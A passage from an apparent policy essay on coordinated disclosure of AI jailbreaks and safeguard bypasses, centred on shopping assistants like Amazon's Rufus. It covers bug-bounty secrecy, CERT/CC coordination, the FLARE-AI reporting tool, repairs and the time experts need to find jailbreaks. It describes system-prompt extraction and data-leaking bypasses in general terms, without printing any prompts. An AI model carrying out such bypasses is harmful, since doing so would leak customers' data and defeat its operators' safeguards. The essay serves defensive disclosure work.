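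The point about patches is a reason not to publish an attack even after a repair, but it applies only weakly to shopping assistants, because their operators can update them for every customer at once. The point about administrators applies better, since someone who has connected an email account to an assistant can disconnect it without seeing the attack.

eWeek's *Killing the Messenger*, an editorial from the same month, accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes. It also made Culp sound more secretive than he was, by suggesting that he wanted security firms to "just whisper the problems to Microsoft". In fact he expected finders to publish a notice once a patch was ready, with the products affected, the damage an attacker could do and the steps users should take. Some of today's agreements with AI researchers forbid even that, so Culp's essay isn't enough to justify them.

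### Who gains more from publication

A more general argument for secrecy has to show that publication helps attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offered a way to judge this in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, responding to a dispute over the language model GPT-2. OpenAI had at first declined to release the model in full in 2019, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics argued that openness would help defenders, as it often does in computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe asked when that is true.

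Shevlane and Dafoe first consider what attackers would have known without publication. If attackers would soon discover a technique themselves, or learn it from one another, publishing it adds little. But Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept the excuse that another team is about to publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

The harm from publishing a bypass also depends on whether attackers can use what they read. A publication may contain everything an attack requires, or only an idea that takes money and expertise to apply. The people who gain most are skilled enough to carry out a published attack but not to invent one. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Its size depends on what the researcher releases, and a ready-made exploit extends it to people with almost no skill, whom security professionals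 call script kiddies.

Defenders may also already know about a bypass, or be unable to use the information. Publication can give them a technical insight or alert them to a danger, but an alert is of little use if the danger was obvious. It is more useful if it leads others to work on a defence.

Publishing a bypass helps defenders only if a good repair exists. Programmers can remove a superficial fault, but perhaps not one in the system's basic design. The repair also has to spread, and while a website's owner can change its code centrally, other repairs require thousands of people to act. The more damaging an attack could be, the more it matters whether publishing the bypass does more good than harm.

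Publishing ordinary software flaws works fairly well. Programmers can often write a complete patch within weeks, updates deliver it to users, and attackers might have found the flaw anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper in which a researcher showed how someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and building owners worldwide would have had to change their locks by hand. The researcher came from computer security, where publishing was normal, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

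### Why AI research may resemble locks more than software

AI systems can imitate people, so those who misuse them often exploit social habits, which are much harder to change than code. For example, Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the phone. The trick worked because people recognize one another by voice, a habit society can't easily give up.

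Software that detects AI-generated speech or text might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. Using it on telephone calls might also require surveillance and would raise false alarms about real people. The defenders are sometimes large technology companies with many AI researchers, who may be the most likely to make the same discovery without help. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

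Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research that gives people a new capability, such as a model that produces convincing fake news. A bypass of a shopping assistant is in some ways closer to an ordinary software flaw. The operator can distribute a repair instantly, which favours publishing. But the assistant's design fundamentally mixes instructions with data, so a repair may only be partial. Shevlane and Dafoe also left out other benefits of openness, such as letting the public hold companies to account. Their framework can show that publishing a bypass would increase misuse, but that doesn't settle whether someone should publish it.

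### What is different about language models

A bypass written in plain language takes about as little skill to use as any attack can, because the reader only has to copy it. In Axios' 2018 article *Computer science's public safety question*, Paul Scharre of CNAS argued that researchers might withhold a harmful finding if it was hard to discover but easy to reproduce. A universal jailbreak for one of the models that resisted FAR.AI's attacks would fit that description, because it would be hard to discover, but a beginner could use the posted text within a minute.

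Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, told Axios that withholding some results would definitely set research back but was still worth doing. Brent Hecht of Northwestern University thought researchers should publish even potentially harmful work, along with a discussion of technologies or policies that might reduce the harm. His advice is hard to follow for a jailbreak that nobody yet knows how to stop.

Some bypasses also transfer between products. If a researcher waits for Amazon to repair Rufus and then publishes the attack, readers can try it on other shops' assistants, including some that run on the same model. Those shops may never have received a report. Secrecy protects them as long as no attacker finds the bypass independently, but it also gives them no reason to look for it.

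The argument for secrecy is strongest when a model's answer could help someone commit mass violence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want much more openness about jailbreaks, cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak chatbots for help with explosives and planning attacks. Reading about a jailbreak doesn't help people avoid a bomb, and fixing the model later doesn't help much either, since attackers keep any instructions it has already given them. The argument assumes that the answer is accurate and adds something to what the attacker could have found elsewhere, which nobody has shown for Rufus.

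### How confidentiality became a condition of reporting

Kendra Albert, a technology lawyer, argues that bug bounties have undermined coordinated disclosure. In a 2025 conference talk, *Everything Old Is New Again*, Albert says some software companies send researchers to a bounty platform and accept reports only under agreements that can forbid publication forever. Albert wants platforms and companies to ban such agreements, and advises researchers that courts wouldn't enforce all of them.

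This criticism is older than AI bounties. Schneier's *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence* cites an investigation by CSO magazine in which Katie Moussouris, former chief policy officer of the bounty platform HackerOne, called the practice a "perversion". HackerOne's co-founder Alex Rice defended private programmes by citing customers' legal, regulatory and risk-management concerns, according to a summary in G5 Cybersecurity's *Bug bounty platforms buy researcher silence, violate labor laws, critics say*. Those concerns explain why a company would want secrecy, but they don't give the public a reason to support it.

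AI developers have a better justification, at least for jailbreaks that concern biological weapons. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak of its filters, and gives the researchers it accepts a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model for testing. If participants published the questions, the test would be less useful, and publishing details of the filters might help attackers. OpenAI turned its temporary contest into a continuing private programme in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). Its participants are also bound by a confidentiality agreement. Both companies require secrecy partly as a condition of access to sensitive material.

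A defender of secrecy can also argue that it should have no end date, because a small change might make a jailbreak work again after a vendor blocks it. Publishing the old text could therefore still give attackers a starting point. A 90-day embargo makes more sense for a software flaw that a patch removes completely.

### Whose reputation the agreements protect

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a dangerous jailbreak early could lead to serious harm, but argue that the current agreements do more for developers' reputations than for public safety. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They also grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by criteria they don't publish, so outsiders can't tell how serious the failures were or how long repairs took. Under Anthropic's lopsided terms, the company may publish anything a participant submits,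 but the participant can freely disclose only that the programme exists and that they belong to it.

A defender could answer that developers do announce some failures. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 researchers took part and that four teams earned a total of $55,000 for successful jailbreaks. The public could learn that people had beaten the filters, but not how. But HackerOne presents the challenge as a success for its customer, and a company can hide a bad result less easily in a public contest than in a private programme.

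The two sides disagree less about working attacks than they appear to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but they want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable wait. A ban on such descriptions is hard to defend on safety grounds, because an attacker gains very little from learning that someone found a jailbreak and that the developer took four months to stop it.

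Some vendors are becoming more open about ordinary software flaws. According to *Expanding Transparency*, Google will automatically publish reports that it receives on or after 1 December 2026 and rewards with $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the flaw is fixed. A defender of secrecy can fairly point out that Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty, so this policy doesn't cover them.

Anthropic's openness about jailbreaks that unlock hacking help is a more awkward comparison. Political pressure may explain why the company treats biology more strictly, but Shevlane and Dafoe's framework also suggests a legitimate reason. Software companies can often patch the flaws a hacker would attack, whereas some viruses still have no vaccine.

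### Warnings to other companies

Indefinite confidentiality can leave other companies exposed to the same attack, but defenders of confidentiality can point to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about jailbreaks and other serious risks. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, and the forum is developing other safety resources that it considers too sensitive to release.

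The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that companies share candidly only if they don't expect sharing to lead to lawsuits, penalties or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum's agreement therefore lets recipients use the information only for safety and security. This concern is a good reason for a private channel between companies. Amazon, which operates Rufus, is a member, so a jailbreak reported to Anthropic could reach it.

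However, the agreement is voluntary, and a researcher can't tell whether a developer has passed a finding on. SpaceXAI and the smaller companies that supply chatbots to shops aren't members. The forum plans to include more AI developers, but a shop with an off-the-shelf chatbot would still depend on its supplier. It would be simpler to let researchers warn other affected companies privately, which would still keep the attack from the public.

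### Pressure without publication

Schneier (2025) argues in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* that private reporting depends on the researcher's ability to threaten publication, which a promise of permanent silence removes.

A defender of keeping bypasses private might reply that developers can face pressure without publication. The unpublished report on Fable 5 put great pressure on Anthropic, but only because it reached the US government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave read the current agreements as barring researchers from telling governments as well as rival developers. A defender who relies on this reply should therefore want an exception for officials.

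The confidentiality agreements may even cause the publicity they are meant to prevent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead of accepting permanent confidentiality. They also suggest that skilled researchers may be avoiding the bounties, citing mostly critical Hacker News comments about OpenAI's biology programme, including one from a specialist reluctant to sign. Those comments are weak evidence. Some people who post jailbreaks want attention or dislike guardrails on principle, and wouldn't report privately under any terms. Higher rewards may persuade others, but they won't help researchers whose careers depend on showing what they have found.

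Moussouris objects to signing at all, asking why anyone would accept a confidentiality agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially when the organization may not pay. But nobody has to join, and those who do receive access and a chance of a large reward. This works well for someone who applies before starting to test, but badly for someone who has already found a dangerous jailbreak and wants to tell the developer, because the bounty may be the only official route for reporting it. A developer could meet much of the objection by accepting such reports from anyone without an agreement, and asking for confidentiality only from people who want the test questions or the money.

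## The case for coordinated disclosure with limits on detail

Many security professionals favour coordinated disclosure with a limit on detail, a middle course between posting a working attack and promising permanent silence. After the embargo, the finder publicly describes what the flaw does and roughly what kind it is, but withholds or delays the details a reader would need to reproduce the attack.

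The 45-day rule for ordinary software flaws works similarly, and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defends it against both secrecy and faster publication. Without a responsible route to publication, people who find flaws often feel they must go public to force the vendor to act. But 45 days is already tight for a large organization, and announcing a flaw that nobody is exploiting may not serve public safety.

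Applying coordinated disclosure to chatbots raises some practical problems. A vendor has to be able to handle the report, someone has to judge how serious the weakness is, and the finding has to reach every company with the same weakness.

### Vendors that are ready for reports

In their joint post *From bugs to bypasses*, two British government bodies, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), discuss how far the methods of software security suit AI bypasses. They welcomed the bounties OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They thought such programmes could help keep a model's safeguards effective after release and encourage people to report what they find.

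The two bodies supported programmes that invite outsiders to report bypasses, which is different from publishing them. The questions they listed for further research included how public and open a programme should be. Their post therefore supports private reporting more clearly than it supports later publication.

The NCSC and the institute also warned developers not to invite reports too early. Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that a developer needs mature security management and disclosure procedures first, or it may mishandle the bypasses that people send in. The NCSC and the institute recommend that a developer review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before opening a programme. It should define the scope clearly enough for participants to know what counts as success, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving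 each a unique ID. Sorting the reports may take a lot of work, and having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer.

Tracking matters especially for a shopping assistant, because its answer depends on the reviews and listings it retrieved, which a screenshot doesn't show. If the finder could send an ID for the conversation, the operator could look up what the model had received.

A small shop that bought its chatbot from a supplier probably has nobody to do this work. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies, including the NCSC, published advice that may help, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). It covers online services as well as software makers. According to WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability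 Disclosure Programs* (2026), the advice allows an outside coordinator to supplement or replace a company's own programme. A shop could then name the coordinator on its website as the contact for reporting flaws.

### A standard report, and protection for the person who sends it

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarize a 2025 paper by 34 authors on the finder's side of the disclosure process. Some of the 34 work at Google, Microsoft and the bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd, so the proposals have supporters inside companies that would have to carry them out, though co-writing the paper doesn't commit their employers. Longpre and Appel argue that many researchers either don't report AI flaws at all or tell only one of the affected developers.

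They propose a standard flaw report that would identify the system, give the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. For flaws in a model's answers, they also want the finder to measure how often the bad answer appears. That figure would have made the Tom's Hardware story about Rufus much easier to judge.

Longpre and Appel propose that vendors publish rules of engagement, which set out what testers may do. Researchers would have a safe harbour unless there was evidence that they had broken those rules. Longpre and Appel point out that ordinary terms of service can deter research by banning "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection. They would also extend reporting programmes from security flaws to flaws in safety and trustworthiness, so the safe harbour would cover many jailbreaks that vendors now exclude.

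A new Disclosure Coordination Center would receive the reports and pass them to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. It would inform the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the delay and consider vendors' requests for more time. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that reporting a flaw before it is fixed is riskier when the flaw affects several systems.

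### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave base their proposals on more dangerous findings, such as jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. They propose narrower confidentiality agreements that would explicitly let researchers report a weakness to governments and to other developers whose models share it. Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm, unlike the contests that run for a month or two on one subject.

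They also want each developer to publish its severity rubric in enough detail for an outside expert to apply it. Ideally, a researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the developer would include it in published statistics. This concern comes from the experience of Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. He and Barton-Cooper report that developers listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee they will act.

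For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks, grade the reports by a common standard, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish with credit and pay them a reward funded by the developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. Publishing these figures is probably the best idea in the proposal, because the public could compare developers' records without seeing any of the attacks.

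It may be hard to get developers to join a clearinghouse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some developers ignore reports partly from fear of lawsuits, since a record that a developer knew of a danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. A clearinghouse would create such a record. But a developer that refused to join would have to explain why.

The two proposals also differ on whether finders can stay anonymous. Longpre and Appel want to allow it, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to know who the finders are. Identity checks make some sense for people who handle instructions for weapons, but much less for a customer who has noticed that a shop's chatbot reveals other people's orders. That customer may give up if reporting the problem requires a passport.

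### How CERT/CC handled two jailbreaks

CERT/CC has already coordinated the disclosure of jailbreaks that affected several companies. Its note of 25 April 2025 described two, one found by David Kuszmar and the other by Jacob Liddle. Kuszmar had earlier reported a ChatGPT jailbreak through CERT/CC. CERT/CC listed eight services as vulnerable to Kuszmar's jailbreak and seven to Liddle's, with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on both lists. It considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but thought the number of affected services increased the risk.

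CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, 50 days before publication. It notified Meta on 18 March, 38 days before publication, and X on 8 April, only 17 days before. Any embargo that covers many companies has the problem that those notified later get less time to respond. Extending the embargo for the last company leaves the other companies' customers uninformed for longer, and each company added means more people know the secret.

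Only DeepSeek sent a statement for the note. It called Kuszmar's finding a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture. It also said the model had hallucinated, or made up, the system prompt and internal parameters in the example. The same may have happened with Rufus. CERT/CC publishes vendors' statements even when it disagrees with them, so readers could compare the two accounts.

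The note gives much less information about repairs, and a reader can't tell from it which services had become safe. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but its entries for the other six companies are all marked "Unknown" and contain no statement. Perhaps some vendors replied informally. Microsoft's Copilot is on both lists of affected services, but the note has no entry for Microsoft.

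Coordination still achieved a good deal. Two people's reports reached seven companies, the finders received credit, and the public got a dated record that left out the prompts. But no retailer appears in the note. A shop whose assistant ran on Claude would have had to see the note and work out for itself whether the jailbreak affected its product.

### What FLARE-AI does, and how far it works

FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting tool meant to make this kind of coordination routine. Before building it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). Only three accept anonymous reports, and eight have some process for sharing reports with other organizations. Their forms range from seven to 53 fields.

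The forms often don't ask for information that recipients need. Developers told the team that they need to know which version of a model someone used and how the person reached it, because the same model may appear on the developer's own website and inside other companies' products. Most forms ask only for the model's name. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms ask whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, although recipients consider this critical when deciding what to handle first.

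On FLARE-AI's form, the finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Other finders fill in at least six fields, and up to 30 if they choose. The software then produces a machine-readable report and suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should receive it.

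The finder chooses which recipients get the report, or downloads it and sends it manually. In the team's design, developers receive the full technical details, while incident databases receive only public information. One submission can therefore give the people who make repairs what they need and give everyone else a description, as the middle position intends.

When it launched on 1 July 2026, however, FLARE-AI could do only part of this. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) called it a demonstration and said it delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to accept them. The form still listed the other suggested recipients, but the finder had to contact them separately.

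Under one working arrangement, CERT/CC staff review reports from FLARE-AI and, if they think it warranted, coordinate disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project and works at the university institute that runs CERT/CC, says people who report a flaw in one product aren't "looking across all the vendors and third-party integrators". CERT/CC can do that, and can issue the standard identification numbers that security teams use to track flaws.

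Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers try early versions on flaws the researchers had already found, and improved the form in response, but they leave a proper evaluation to later work. They also leave to later work the question of flaws that pass from a model into products built on it, which is the usual situation with shopping assistants. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, none of them a retailer. A finder could probably use FLARE-AI to write a good report about a shop's assistant and get it to CERT/CC, but would still have to contact the shop.

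### A worked example

Suppose a researcher finds a bypass that makes a furniture shop's assistant, which runs on another company's model, reveal another customer's delivery address. She tests it on two accounts of her own, so she sees only her own address, and she stops once it works.

A researcher who finds a bypass should tell the shop first, because the shop decides what customer data the assistant can reach and can cut off access the same day. The researcher should also try the bypass on the model developer's own service, if the terms allow. If it works there, the developer needs a report too, since other shops may have the same weakness. If it fails, the shop's own design is the more likely cause, though the developer may have put extra filters on its own service.

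The researcher should read the rules of any bounty programme before she sends a report. If they restrict what she can publish or whom she can tell, she may be able to avoid those restrictions by writing to the shop's ordinary security contact or reporting directly to CERT/CC.

On 2 November 2026 she sends the shop the effect, the steps, the times of her tests, how often the bypass worked, and her planned publication date. A 45-day deadline would fall on 17 December, and Project Zero's 90-day deadline on 31 January. The shorter period seems reasonable because the shop can stop this leak of addresses on its own servers. The shop will probably object to a deadline in its Christmas season, but that is also when the largest number of people would give it their addresses. If the shop shows her a nearly finished fix, she can allow an extra week or two. If she learns that someone is already using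 the flaw, she should publish a warning sooner.

Her countdown to publication starts when she sends the report, even if nobody replies. CERT/CC similarly plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor (*An Overview of the Coordination Process*). Otherwise a vendor could extend an embargo indefinitely by not replying.

By 16 November the shop hasn't answered. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* gives a finder in this position two options, to publish alone or to ask a coordinator to keep trying. It says vendors often become easier to reach after someone has published a flaw or two without them. Asking a coordinator is the better choice here because customers' addresses are at risk. The finder can use a pseudonym on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* and ask CERT/CC not to give the shop her contact details. If she wants CISA itself to act,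 she should check which form to use, because CISA planned to accept reports only through a new platform after 17 November.

If CERT/CC takes the case and writes to the shop that day, its 45-day disclosure period ends on 31 December. But it may decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are busy. She could then ask the model developer to contact the shop, which buys access to the model either directly or through another company. If that fails, she can tell the shop she plans to publish and do so on her own on 17 December, as CERT/CC acknowledges some finders do.

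| Recipient | What the researcher provides | When |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | The full steps, her evidence and the planned publication date | 2 November |
| The model developer | The same, if the bypass also works on its own service | 2 November |
| CERT/CC | The full steps and a record of her attempts to reach the shop | 16 November, if the shop hasn't answered |
| Customers and the press | The shop's name, the effect, the general kind of flaw, the dates and any reply | After a repair, or on 17 December without one (31 December if CERT/CC takes the case) |
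| Other researchers | The steps | After a repair, once other shops have had time to check; until then, only privately |

If the shop claims to have repaired the flaw, the researcher tests it again with her own two accounts before she publishes. If the repair has failed, she tells the shop and keeps to her planned publication date. Her notice should then advise the shop to disconnect the assistant from its order records, and advise customers not to give the assistant personal details. She still withholds the steps of the attack, but CERT/CC or a journalist with a copy of them can confirm that it works if the shop denies it.

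Most of the restrictions in coordinated disclosure would be excessive if a researcher had only got a shopping assistant to write an essay. She could tell the shop as a courtesy and publish when she liked.

### Objections from both sides

People who favour full disclosure can object that customers stay uninformed during the embargo. In the example, someone who orders a sofa on 3 November gives an address to a shop whose assistant leaks, and the people who know this say nothing for six weeks. Project Zero's practice of announcing early that a report exists would help a little. But customers can't do much with a notice that a shop's assistant has an unspecified flaw, and a more specific notice would help attackers find the flaw.

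An early warning is therefore most useful when customers can protect themselves, for instance by disconnecting an email account. The researcher can also ask the shop to switch off the affected feature immediately. If the shop agrees, this protects customers even if they haven't been warned.

They can also object that the public has to trust the coordinator. Outsiders may learn little even when the process works as planned, as the six "Unknown" entries in CERT/CC's note show. A coordinator could address much of this objection by retesting each bypass after the embargo and publishing each company's result, without revealing anything about the method.

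People who favour secrecy worry instead that a general description may be enough for someone else to find the method. CERT/CC's note contains no prompts, but it explains the approach behind each jailbreak in a few sentences and reports that almost the same wording worked on several services, so a patient reader could experiment from there. Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University, told Rowe that generative AI also shortens the time between disclosure and attack by turning published demonstration code into usable tools. He gave no figures, and his example supports withholding demonstration code more than it supports withholding a general description.

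The finder can respond by publishing the effect but not the kind of flaw. This makes the notice safer, but other shops can't tell from it whether their own assistants are at risk. Someone then has to warn them privately, which is why shared routing matters so much to the middle position. *Policy Pulse* makes a similar point when it calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

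Private warnings are also risky, because any company that receives the full steps could leak them. Longpre and colleagues admit that gathering reports in one place could attract attackers looking for unrepaired flaws. FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report on its servers by default, but the companies and coordinators that receive the report do, and a small shop that failed to protect its customers' addresses may also fail to protect its copy.

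## Can a bypass be repaired, and does publicity speed it?

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the vendor will repair the flaw, ideally before the embargo ends. But when a chatbot's vendor announces a repair, it may have blocked only the reported bypass, made a whole class of bypasses harder, or limited what the assistant can access, so that a bypass still works but does less damage.

### What a retailer can repair alone

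A retailer can usually block a reported bypass without help, by rewriting the system prompt or adding a filter that catches similar requests. It can then test the block by trying the bypass again. But a small variation may still get through. Radware, for example, found a way around OpenAI's first fix for the Gmail theft.

Making a whole class of bypasses harder is mostly the model developer's job. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes three layers of protection: training the model to refuse, running separate classifiers that check for abuse, and looking for misuse afterwards. A retailer can add its own classifiers and close abusive accounts, but it can't retrain a model it rents.

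A small shop can, however, choose a different model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its tests on four leading models, estimates that the cost of reliably jailbreaking them varies more than a hundredfold. The shop might therefore gain more by changing its supplier than by writing filters. The gain could be smaller for an assistant like Rufus, which sends questions to several models, because an attacker may only need to reach the weakest one.

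The most dependable repair for leaks and unwanted orders is to limit what the assistant can access and do, because this doesn't rely on the model's behavior. The retailer can restrict the assistant to the logged-in customer's order records, so that even a completely manipulated model can't fetch someone else's address. It can also require the customer to approve every purchase. Limiting access makes the assistant less useful, since one that can't see past orders can't reorder from them. It also doesn't prevent jailbreaks in which the answer itself is harmful.

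| Repair | Who can make it | Works best against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking one reported bypass | The retailer or the model developer | A bypass that is already spreading | Variations may still work |
| Making a class of bypasses harder | Mostly the model developer | Jailbreaks that produce dangerous answers | Skilled attackers can still succeed |
| Limiting what the assistant can reach | The retailer | Leaks of customer data and unwanted purchases | The assistant loses useful features |

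A finder who hears that a flaw is fixed should ask what the vendor changed. Suppose a shop's chatbot has been revealing customers' addresses. If the shop has only blocked the reported wording, the addresses are probably still at risk. The finder can publish with much less worry if the shop has cut the assistant off from other customers' records, even if the model is as easy to mislead as before.

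### Whether jailbreaks need long-term work

Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty partly because it thinks fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, saying that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, and that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

Both claims could be true. Google may be talking about a model that resists jailbreaks in general, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave are talking about one known family of jailbreaks. A developer could block one family every month for years and still have others left to block.

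The disagreement affects whether a developer should want reports. Every good report is valuable if a few examples are enough to block a class of bypasses, but the developer may learn very little from one more example if only years of research will help.

FAR.AI's tests give some support to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The group's attacks broke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but failed against two rival models, so better defences than Google's already exist. The tests don't show how long those defences took to build, or whether reports from outsiders helped. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so the support isn't independent.

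Even if Google is right that a lasting solution will take years, a developer can block particular jailbreaks in the meantime, just as people patch individual flaws in old software that needs replacing. Google's argument better supports not paying for every jailbreak than not accepting reports of them.

### How long experts need to find a bypass

The best public measurements of progress come from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

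The testers also recorded how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. It took 10 minutes for one leading system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. Because these were different systems, the figures don't show how much either one improved after repairs. The institute attributes the progress to safety training, extra monitoring, and more effort by developers to find and fix jailbreaks quickly.

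In the 10-minute test, the expert used a flaw that was already public but still unrepaired in a leading system. This counts against the idea that publication reliably leads to a repair. The later system required a new jailbreak, so some of the difference between the two times may reflect better blocking of known attacks.

The institute's Xander Davies gave more of these figures that month in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). He said one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. He called time "a pretty rough metric", and it depends on who is attacking and what they already know.

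Davies attributes the gains to deliberate investment more than to models getting smarter. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a standard test of ability with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Ability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so a retailer that upgrades to a more capable model can't assume it will be harder to bypass.

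We also can't infer much from the seven hours about Rufus writing essays. Developers try hard to stop their models from helping with biological weapons, but writing essays and software is part of what they sell. A developer is unlikely to train a general model to refuse those requests just because one customer runs a shop, so the retailer still has to restrict the assistant to shopping.

The institute has since published more results, but apparently no comparison of the same kind. Its testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had identified for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

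The tests that took seven hours and then six covered different models and subjects, so they don't show a decline. Six hours is long for a subject other than biology, given the 10 minutes that Davies reported for one model. OpenAI may have extended its stronger protections to hacking, but two measurements can't establish that.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can search for jailbreaks, the number of hours an expert needs to find one becomes a less useful measure of safety. Davies had warned that attackers improved each time defenders did, and that the field was "a long way from cracking it".

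OpenAI's own figures are more encouraging. In its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, OpenAI reports that its newer model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still didn't refuse about one request in 12, though filters outside the model might stop some of those. But OpenAI chose the tests, and an attacker can keep trying after a refusal.

Before and around the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, an AI processor, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI then found none with its own attacks. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Heavy investment seems to make jailbreaks much harder to find, but it hasn't eliminated them.

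### What the Rufus record can show

Tenable's bypass of Rufus kept working after Amazon updated the assistant, and Tenable's researchers found other bypasses. At least some of Amazon's updates in August and September 2024 therefore weren't enough to stop bypasses, but Amazon may have made all of them for other reasons.

Tenable could still extract an apparent system prompt weeks after Lasso had published one, so publicity had not ended the problem. This is only slight evidence about publicity, though. Amazon may have blocked Lasso's method while Tenable used another, or it may have decided that the prompt contained nothing worth protecting.

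The Rufus findings from 2024 to 2026 concern different behaviour, from advice about weapons to a question about robotics. Rufus also changed as Amazon added Claude and other models, so a new failure in 2026 might come from a weakness that didn't exist in 2024. Taken together, the findings therefore don't show that Amazon never managed to fix Rufus.

Nobody has tried the same set of bypasses on successive versions of Rufus and published the results. People also tend to publish only successes, so we can't tell from published reports how many attempts failed. The journalists who tested Rufus in March 2026 were unusual in also reporting refusals.

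Retesting would have to involve many attempts, because a language model can give different answers to the same message. For the same reason, a single refusal is weak evidence of a repair, and a single screenshot is weak evidence of how often a bypass works. If a bypass works one time in 10, someone who tries it 10 times has about a 35% chance of seeing only failures and wrongly concluding that the vendor has repaired it. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 29 attempts.

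OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company retests new models against jailbreaks found in earlier testing. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 says the company also reproduces reported jailbreaks, tries to prevent them and tests them again. Amazon may do the same with Rufus and its successor, but it hasn't published results that would let customers judge.

### What happened with ordinary software

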